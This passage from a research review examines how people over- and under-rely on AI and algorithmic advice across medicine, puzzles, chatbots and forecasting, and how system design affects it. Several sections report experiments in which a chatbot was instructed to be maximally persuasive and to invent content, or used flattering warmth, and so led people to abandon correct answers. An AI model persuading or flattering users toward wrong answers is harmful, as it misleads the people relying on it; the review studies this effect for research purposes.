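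Greater difficulty may not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners who prescribed without help were less accurate on difficult scenarios than on medium ones, but difficulty had no effect on how often wrong advice led them to give up a right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the maze and crowd-counting experiments, in which people followed more wrong advice on harder versions of the task. The results may differ because doctors can check a prescription against a reference or their own knowledge even when the case is difficult, whereas checking was impractical with the largest crowds.

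*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examines how the same students used the drug reference. They were about as likely to open the relevant page in complex scenarios as in simple ones. But those who used the reference spent 34% of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 20% in complex ones. Based on the median time per scenario, this is about a minute of reading in both cases. Spread over all the medicines, that is roughly 18 seconds per medicine in a simple scenario and 8 seconds in a complex one.

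Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when the alerts were on, and those who read less made more mistakes. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that described the problem, compared with 35% without alerts. An alert system can apparently make people read less and pay less attention to what they do read.

In a second analysis of the prescribing data, students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it. This counts against the 2017 review's suggestion that reducing people's cognitive load could limit automation bias. The students who missed the medicine may have found the work easy because they weren't checking much. If so, making the work easier would not help unless the checking itself became easier.

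### Beating the better of the two alone

The prescribing experiment compared students who had an aid with students who had none. A stricter test is whether people with an aid do better than both people alone and the aid alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured all three conditions, with 370 effect sizes. It used Hedges' *g*, a standardised difference like *d* but corrected for small samples.

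People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (*g* = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the people were better (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from one set of experiments.

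| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird result supports this. Choosing at random between answers that are right 81% and 73% of the time could not produce 90% accuracy, so people must have followed the AI more often when it was right. The hotel review result can be explained without this ability. Someone who took the AI's answer on a random 78% of reviews and gave their own on the rest would also score 69%, and would do better by always taking the AI's answer.

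If complexity reduces people's accuracy more than the program's, many complex tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. People will then rely on the program more than they would on an easy task and accept more of its mistakes, but still rely on it less than would be best on average. The same person can therefore rely on the program too much in individual cases and too little overall.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not code task complexity, so this is an inference from who performed better. They found that human-AI combinations did worse on decisions, where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), than on tasks where people created something (*g* = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). The type of participant made no significant difference.

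*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments narrowed that gap to −0.20. The second comparison comes from only 54 experiments, because fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes came with a measure of the AI alone.

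The update gives less reason to expect AI to help skilled people. People with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger. The large gain that the 2024 analysis found for stronger humans may therefore have been specific to older systems or to the tasks researchers chose. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this comparison is between studies, so dividing the work may not have been the reason.

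### When a task is both complex and unfamiliar

Complexity makes advice more laborious to check, and familiarity gives people more to check it with. The two should therefore interact. From the mechanisms alone, one would expect something like this:

| | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | Few errors, and some underreliance when the advice contradicts a confident person | Overreliance if checking takes knowledge, but little if it only takes care |
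| Complex task | Underreliance if experts stick to their first answer, or overreliance if checking takes too long | Overreliance |

Raees and Papangelis summarise earlier work as showing that people without expertise rely too much on AI, especially as a task becomes more complex. Testing this claim requires comparing experts and novices on both simple and complex tasks. Suppose wrong advice misleads experts on 10% of simple cases and 20% of complex ones, and misleads novices on 20% of simple cases. If the effects of complexity and lack of expertise merely add up, wrong advice should mislead novices on 30% of complex cases. Only a higher figure would show that complexity increases this error more for novices than for experts. The available experiments usually test only one or two of these four combinations, and often vary difficulty instead of complexity.

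Few studies have looked at experts doing simple tasks, probably because experts seldom need advice on them. The later X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues shows how little they stand to gain. Marks on the image that explained the advice helped radiologists little on most cases, but usually helped physicians from other specialties. On one case that participants found much harder, the marks helped the radiologists considerably too. Difficulty seems to have made the experts more like the non-experts, but this was a single case. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment also can't show whether either group would have caught a mistake.

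For novices on simple tasks, the best evidence comes from tasks that require no special knowledge. People overrelied little in small mazes, and they gave less weight to doubled estimates of a crowd's size when the crowd was small enough to count. There is no direct evidence on simple questions that require specific knowledge, such as whether a dose is normal for a drug the person has never heard of. These questions matter because a novice may not realise that she can't judge the answer.

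Researchers have paid the most attention to experts working on hard cases, especially in radiology. These experts make both kinds of error. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), a reanalysis of mammogram readings, comes closest to testing how skill and difficulty interact. The six most discerning readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they had computer prompts, the opposite of what we would expect if skill protected people most on hard cases. But all the readers were professionals, so the study only compares more and less skilled experts.

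In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI and asked them to rate mammograms on a standard scale. Physician's Weekly breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Experience of the radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
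| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience had a large effect on radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own. They also don't separate easy mammograms from difficult ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues that found that automation bias was particularly strong in ambiguous cases, which are presumably hard for experts too.

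Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice on specialist tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the oesophagus. They ended up with a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases, and corrected a mistake after a correct suggestion in 8%. Non-experts were more likely than experts to make these corrections, while experts were more likely to abandon a right answer that matched the AI's suggestion. These odd reversals may reflect second thoughts about the images more than dislike of the AI.

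Two other comparisons suggest what domain knowledge adds, although neither varied complexity. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, the online participants made more mistakes than the tutors in most conditions with AI suggestions. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions. The tutors therefore seem to have been better at resisting wrong advice, apart from any greater skill at the task. But this advantage disappeared when the AI gave only written reasons for its answer, so a plausible argument may have been enough to mislead people who knew the subject.

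*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* compares laypeople on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. In cases where the AI's advice was misleading, both groups were right about 51% of the time before seeing it. Afterwards, the laypeople were right 34% of the time and the professionals 44%. The professionals were more resistant to both wrong and right advice. They kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong (85%, compared with 67%), but switched to right advice much less often (10%, compared with 31%). Expertise may not be the reason, though, because the tasks were so different.

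Direct evidence is thinnest on tasks that are both complex and unfamiliar, where theory most clearly predicts overreliance. Lyell and colleagues' study of students is a partial test, since most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair and few had trained on prescribing systems. Wrong alerts misled them badly, but no more on complex scenarios than on simple ones, and the study had no experienced doctors for comparison. Lyell and colleagues suggest varying both the prescribers' experience and how common the medicines are, which would come much closer to testing all four combinations of complexity and familiarity.

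People may also avoid tasks that are too hard for them. In Allen and Choudhury's experiment, the newest IT workers tended to leave the harder tickets for someone else, even though the tool's top recommendation was usually right. Most other experiments require participants to answer every question, so some of the overreliance they find may come from people who would have asked a colleague in an ordinary workplace.

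## Do the findings carry over to conversational AI systems?

The findings about difficult tasks seem to carry over to conversational AI fairly well, while those about familiar tasks carry over less clearly. People follow a chatbot more when they are unsure of their own answer, and they are then more likely to accept its mistakes. People who know a subject well, or feel that they do, follow it less in some studies and more in others. Few experiments with these systems have varied complexity or familiarity, so much of the evidence is indirect.

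| Earlier finding or claim | With conversational AI |
|---|---|
| People rely more on advice when a task is harder | Partly confirmed: they rely more when unsure, but not when short of time |
| They are worse at rejecting wrong advice on harder tasks | Partly confirmed, for questions they are unsure about |
| Difficulty increases reliance on algorithms slightly more than reliance on people | Apparently untested |
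| People trust an algorithm less after seeing its errors | Confirmed, provided they find out that its answers were wrong |
| They follow less wrong advice when accuracy pays more | Confirmed, although the experiment also added feedback |
| People who know a domain give advice less weight | Mixed |
| A program helps people with moderate experience most | Contradicted in a call centre, where the newest staff gained most |
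| People are reluctant to take personal advice from algorithms | Partly confirmed by the preferences they state, but not by what they report doing |
| Complexity increases overreliance more in unfamiliar domains | Apparently untested |

### How a conversation differs from a number

Asking a chatbot for advice differs from most of the earlier experiments, in which the experimenter chose the question, the participant gave a first answer, and the advice was a number or a short verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee chooses the question herself and decides which details to mention. She may not have an answer in mind. The reply is several paragraphs of suggestions with reasons, and she can argue with it. She can also use the same chatbot to reword an email or explain a tax treaty, so its success with one request is weak evidence of how well it will handle the next.

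Weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice, has no obvious counterpart in conversations with a chatbot. If someone planned to rest their knee and the chatbot suggests exercises and a visit to a physiotherapist, researchers can't measure the distance between the two plans. Instead, they count how often people end up with the chatbot's answer, or ask them later whether they followed its advice.

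How people ask can matter more than whether they follow the answer. In a randomised trial described by the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, identified possible conditions and decided what to do. According to the trial's paper in *Nature Medicine*, language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios when given the full text. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35%, no more often than people who used their usual sources. Some of the model users had left out important details. Researchers can't detect this problem in a judge-advisor experiment, because the advisor already has all the facts.

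A conversation can also make the same advice much more persuasive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in the third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each of the five questions with a language model for up to five minutes, while others saw only one line stating the model's answer.

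On the last question, the advice was always wrong and the student's first answer was always right. Students had been 95% confident in that answer on average, but 42% gave it up after a conversation with the chatbot, compared with 17% after a single line of advice. An ordinary chatbot would probably do less harm, because the researchers had told this one to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up.

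In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites work in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers. But in an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it justified the advice badly.

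### When people are unsure

In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, with 251 students in total, each student's last conversation with the chatbot was about a question they felt unsure of. Their confidence averaged a little over 20%, and the chatbot always argued for the other answer. In the second experiment, where students never learned whether the chatbot had been right, about 89% switched to its answer. In the third experiment, where students felt confident, between 38% and 48% switched under the same conditions.

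Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the unsure students in the first experiment would have switched by chance, since people who are nearly guessing may guess differently the second time. But within each experiment, each extra 10 points of confidence also lowered the odds of switching, by about 11% in the first and 24% in the second. This fits the crowd-counting experiments, where lower confidence seemed to explain part of why people relied more on advice when the pictures were hard.

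Being unsure also seems to have made students less selective about which advice they followed. The first conversation was always about a question they had answered confidently, and when the chatbot disagreed with them, 84% switched if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the last question in the first experiment, which they were unsure about, 76% switched if it was right and 82% if it was wrong. Similarly, people in the crowd-counting experiments discounted wrong advice on easy pictures but not on hard ones.

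The researchers sorted questions by confidence rather than making some harder, so these results are about how difficult a question was for a particular student. They don't show the effect of complexity, because every question was a short choice between two answers.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made a task harder by limiting the time. Participants in their three experiments solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

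In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could consult it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when there was no chatbot, and people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. If it affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 / 0.528), which is still a lot for puzzles that take a minute to check.

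The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%, so it made the task harder. Yet people under time pressure consulted the chatbot slightly less often (50% of the time, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%). This seems to contradict the idea that people rely more on AI as a task gets harder, but the limit also made the chatbot harder to use, because typing a question takes time.

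Voorter (2026) found the same result in a much smaller experiment, a bachelor's thesis titled *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*. Time pressure had no effect on how often the 71 participants followed advice in a money game, whether the advice was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from another participant. Shaw and Nave expect complex tasks and a lack of domain knowledge to make cognitive surrender more likely, but they did not vary either in their experiments.

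People may also rely on a chatbot less if they think a question is hard for the chatbot itself. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question and could also search the web. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, was right on three of the six questions for each person. Participants who thought a question was harder for the chatbot agreed with it far less often, whether it was right or wrong.

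People rated the difficulty after answering, so it is unclear which caused which. Someone who had rejected the chatbot's answer might well conclude that the question had been too hard for it. If people believed this before they rejected the answer, the result would resemble the forecasting studies in which people avoided algorithms on uncertain tasks.

An unsure person can also decline to answer, as the newest IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's experiment often did with difficult tickets. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to decline when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

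### Finding out that the chatbot was wrong

People often turn away from an algorithm after seeing its errors, but chatbot users may never see the errors. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues tested how much seeing them matters. The chatbot answered the first four questions all correctly for some students and all incorrectly for others, and only some students learned the correct answers. The table shows how many students then accepted its wrong advice on the fifth question.

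| Form of advice | Told the correct answers? | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Single line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Single line | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who knew the correct answers were much more likely to follow a chatbot that had been right than one that had always been wrong. The other students followed both kinds of chatbot about equally, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. They had learned nothing they could use from four conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong, although they had been confident about the questions in those conversations.

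A table in Jones and colleagues' paper suggests that people can gain trust as well as lose it, although they conclude that people start with high trust and lose it rather than gain it. Knowing about a bad record reduced persuasion among students from 48% to 21%, and knowing about a good one raised it from 38% to 67%. The good record did harm here because it made students more likely to give up a right answer.

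In their fourth experiment, students trusted language models more often than human advisors (83% compared with 65%), and a good record increased their trust in the models more than in the people. This is consistent with algorithm appreciation, but the models may also have argued better than the people, since both made their own arguments, unlike the advisors in the experiments by Logg and colleagues.

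Shaw and Nave's third experiment also used feedback. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92%, compared with 88%), so they were more selective about its advice rather than more averse to it. This agrees with the maze experiment, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance, but Shaw and Nave added the money and the feedback together, so either could be responsible.

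Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on the person than on the question. Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages participants opened. Of the 199 people, 82 looked at ordinary websites on every question and 63 never did. If people weighed the effort of checking against the risk of error each time, more of them would probably check some answers and not others. However, all six questions were obscure, so participants had little reason to treat them differently.

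In all these experiments, the researchers set the chatbot's error rate, usually at about 50%. Current systems make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people who use them will have less practice at catching errors. The earlier studies of automation suggest that they will also check the answers less carefully.

### Knowing the subject

The largest study of experience with a conversational system, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. The assistant suggested replies during each customer chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

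Experienced agents also followed the suggestions less at first. Those with more than a year in the job followed about 30% of them, compared with about 37% for those with less than three months. The gap closed within about five months. This supports the earlier finding that people who know a domain give advice less weight, but suggests that this can change when they use a system every day. Most laboratory experiments are too short to show such a change.

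The gains for new support agents contradict Allen and Choudhury's finding that a tool was most helpful to IT workers with moderate experience and set back the newest. The results probably differ because the users had to judge different things. A new support agent can read a suggested reply and see whether it makes sense, and a poor one wastes a few minutes. The IT workers saw only a short label, and a wrong choice could disrupt other systems.

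Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. It saved less on common problems, which agents already knew how to handle, and on the rarest ones, because the assistant's training data had too few examples. This comparison shows where the assistant was useful, but it doesn't show whether agents followed it more on those problems.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a similar link between confidence and scrutiny. The survey covered 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident that they could do the task themselves reported thinking more critically about the AI's output, while those who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically. However, confidence in one's own ability is not the same as experience, and self-reports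 may miss times when people stopped thinking critically without noticing.

Yazan and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic agreed with it more. Someone one standard deviation above average in familiarity had about 1.5 times the odds of accepting the wrong answer. People who felt more familiar also agreed more when the chatbot was right, so they seem to have been more accepting in general and no better at judging its answers.

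This doesn't show that knowledge makes people gullible, because participants rated their familiarity after reading a fluent answer, which may itself have made the topic feel familiar. Few of them probably knew much about mirror tests or the biodiversity of South America, so the study compares people who knew little with people who knew slightly more. The link was also not statistically significant when the analysis combined right and wrong answers. Still, feeling familiar with a topic evidently didn't make people less gullible.

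*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that novices are more easily persuaded by fluent or technical-sounding replies because they have no basis for judging them. This is plausible, but *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) shows that experts can be misled too. In this experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4.

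On a set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The researchers designed another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find it.

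Current models would probably solve that task, so the experiment is no longer a guide to what AI can do, but its result about people may still hold. The consultants knew this kind of work well, and most could have solved the problem unaided, but many still accepted a persuasive wrong answer. They had no sign that this task was different from the ones GPT-4 did well. How hard a task was for people did not determine whether GPT-4 could do it, which fits the finding by Vafa and colleagues that people misjudge the limits of a language model's abilities.

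### Seeming to understand the user

Unlike a bare number, a chatbot can also influence people through its manner. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults to make six judgements comparing populations. After each one, an AI recommended the answer they had not chosen. For some participants, it also acknowledged their perspective, called their first answer understandable and tailored its recommendation to their reasoning. For others, it gave the same recommendation neutrally.

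The version of the AI that seemed to understand people raised their odds of switching from a wrong answer to a right one by about 80%, and from a right answer to a wrong one by about 50%. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance, so although this version influenced people more, it didn't clearly make them more selective about which advice they followed. Mizrak and colleagues can't tell which part of the message was responsible, because it combined several changes.

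Yazan and colleagues found something similar with a warm chatbot that used emojis and called each question amazing. People's odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot. Yazan and colleagues present warmth as a cause of overreliance, but the odds of agreeing with right answers rose almost as much. That second increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

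Neither experiment varied how hard the questions were or compared people with different levels of knowledge. Manner may matter most when people can't judge the content, but that is still a guess. Manner also complicates comparisons with older research, because a chatbot may be more persuasive than a calculator for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Personal advice

Many people follow a chatbot's personal advice, although the earlier experiments suggested that people are reluctant to use algorithms for personal matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies.

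Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People followed advice on health most often (73%), then relationships (71%) and careers (65%). Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share from 74% to 78%. This small increase is consistent with the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, which found that people dislike AI where they want personal treatment.

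People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. They followed advice most often on problems of medium severity, but 62% still followed it on the most severe problems. There was no clear link between following advice and how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming the advised action was. However, severity is different from complexity. Choosing a pension, for example, may be more complicated than deciding whether to leave a violent partner, but less grave.

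Luettgau and colleagues report no sign of algorithm aversion, but their trial could hardly have found any, because nobody received advice from a human. The figures are also self-reported, so a person who was given several suggestions could say they had followed the advice after following only the easiest one.

Studies that do compare AI advice with human advice give a less favourable picture of AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) found that people rated ChatGPT's advice on dating and relationships above advice from ordinary online participants, but rated it lower when they knew it came from ChatGPT. According to Voorter, this study and an earlier one show that people prefer AI for technology and analytical tasks, and humans for relationships and social tasks. That fits Castelo and colleagues' results with advertisements for dating and financial advice.

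The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it. The preference was weaker for matters that felt distant or unimportant to them. This need not conflict with the British trial, because someone who would rather ask a friend may still follow a chatbot's advice once she has asked for it.

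Nobody can say how much of this is overreliance, because most personal questions have no correct answer to check the advice against. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being instead. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and no different two to three weeks later. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true among people who received advice about their hobbies. The people who followed advice may simply have been more willing to make changes in their lives, whatever the chatbot told them.

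## How should a system adapt its advice to complex or unfamiliar tasks?

A system should make its advice easier to check as a task gets harder, and present its own answer less forcefully when the user is more likely than the system to be right. Experiments directly support only parts of this recommendation. Many tested ways to get people to accept good advice, but designs that do this can also make people worse at rejecting bad advice.

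Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a new design makes people follow ten more of every 100 recommendations that contradict their own answers. If the program is right in 80 of those 100 disagreements, people will change about eight wrong answers to right ones and two right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of about six. If the program is right in only 40, they will correct about four answers and spoil six, a net loss of about two.

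Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23). Changes to the setting in which people interact with the algorithm worked best, with a moderate effect (0.55).

These figures measure acceptance of advice, not the quality of decisions. Two of the ideas Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither helps the user judge whether a particular recommendation is correct, so both would probably make people follow more incorrect advice as well as more correct advice.

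| Measure | Effect on use of right advice | Effect on use of wrong advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting people adjust the answer | More people choose the algorithm | No separate measure | People often make good forecasts worse |
| Revealing the method | Less use if the method seems too simple | No test | Can put people off a good algorithm |
| Stating overall accuracy | More use, especially of accurate sources | No separate measure | Hides which answers are doubtful |
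| Forcing a pause | Perhaps slightly less use | Less use | More effort and a system that seems more complex |
| Supporting the user's own reasoning | Unclear | Less use in a study of pilots | More effort and fewer new ideas |

### Letting people adjust the answer

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could choose to use a model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

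The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to care more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it. Allowing small adjustments also made people more willing to use human advice. In another study, it raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

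In the first round of a third study, with 818 people, those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made more accurate forecasts than those who could change them freely. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
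| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so these figures partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But people were randomly assigned to have either limited or free adjustment among their options, and those offered limited adjustment did better. The benefit came from people using the model when they would otherwise have ignored it. Their adjustments did not clearly improve on the model.

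However, a tight limit on adjustments also stops a user from rejecting the model's answer outright when she has information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test professional forecasters. Limited adjustment therefore seems best suited to tasks where the user has little information of her own, which will often be unfamiliar ones.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found nearly the same effect with a different task. They had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use them, compared with 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. The average error was 128 bicycles in the first group and 110 in the second. A third group, whose members all saw the model's predictions and could change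 them freely, had an average error of 100. But the model's own average error was about 80, so most people in every group would probably have done better by accepting its predictions unchanged.

### Revealing how the algorithm works

Showing people how an algorithm reaches its answers has a less reliable effect. Half of the participants in the bicycle experiment saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors changed the model's predictions. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graphs may have slightly improved accuracy, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting such a small effect would have required about 1,300 participants.

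Revealing an algorithm's method can also make people less willing to use its advice. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products, each shown with a chart of its sales in the previous ten periods. All then saw the same forecasts as advice. Some were told only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Others were told that it had averaged the last ten periods, and a third group read about a neural network, a far more complex method that learns from examples.

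| What people learned about the method | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 111 |
| An average of ten periods | 0.36 | 135 |
| A neural network | 0.56 | 107 |

Demand in this experiment varied randomly around a constant level, so the average was the best possible forecast, with an error of only 66. People who read about the average understood their algorithm best but used it least. The more they thought the method was too simple for the task, the less weight they gave its advice. People who thought a method was more complicated than necessary gave its advice no less weight than those who thought it was about right.

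*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the effect of revealing an algorithm's method depends on whether the method seems to fit the task. In its second experiment, participants knew from the start that demand varied around a constant level. Telling them that the advice was an average made no clear difference to the weight they gave it, presumably because they could see why an average was enough. A designer who reveals a simple method should probably also explain why the task doesn't need a more complex one.

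That explanation may be harder to give for a complex task, where a simple rule is more likely to look inadequate. This is only a guess, because both experiments used the same kind of forecasting problem. All the advice was good, so the experiments can't show whether knowing the method helps people catch a bad forecast.

A system can also show people the separate assessments behind a recommendation. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed advice more when they saw the two assessments agree, even if the advice was wrong, but seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the program's reliability. This would remove the false reassurance that comes from seeing them agree, but it is still a proposal.

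### Stating how accurate the advice is

People use advice more when they know how accurate its source is. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants used advice from all three more when they were told how accurate the source was, and they used the more accurate sources more. They expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but this expectation did not lead them to use those systems' advice more.

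An accuracy figure can help people choose between a good system and a poor one, but it is less useful for spotting a good system's mistakes, particularly on hard questions. Suppose a program gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and four fifths of the questions are easy. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which would badly mislead someone with a hard question. Separate figures for easy and hard questions would be better, provided the system can classify questions by difficulty.

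A system could also state its confidence in each answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them, but missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants also saw its confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestions and reasons.

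This result came from one display in one task, so it doesn't show that stating confidence is useless. A chatbot's wording also has to match its stated confidence, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

### Making people pause

Buçinca and colleagues were mainly interested in "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Some participants had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

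| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a pause or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
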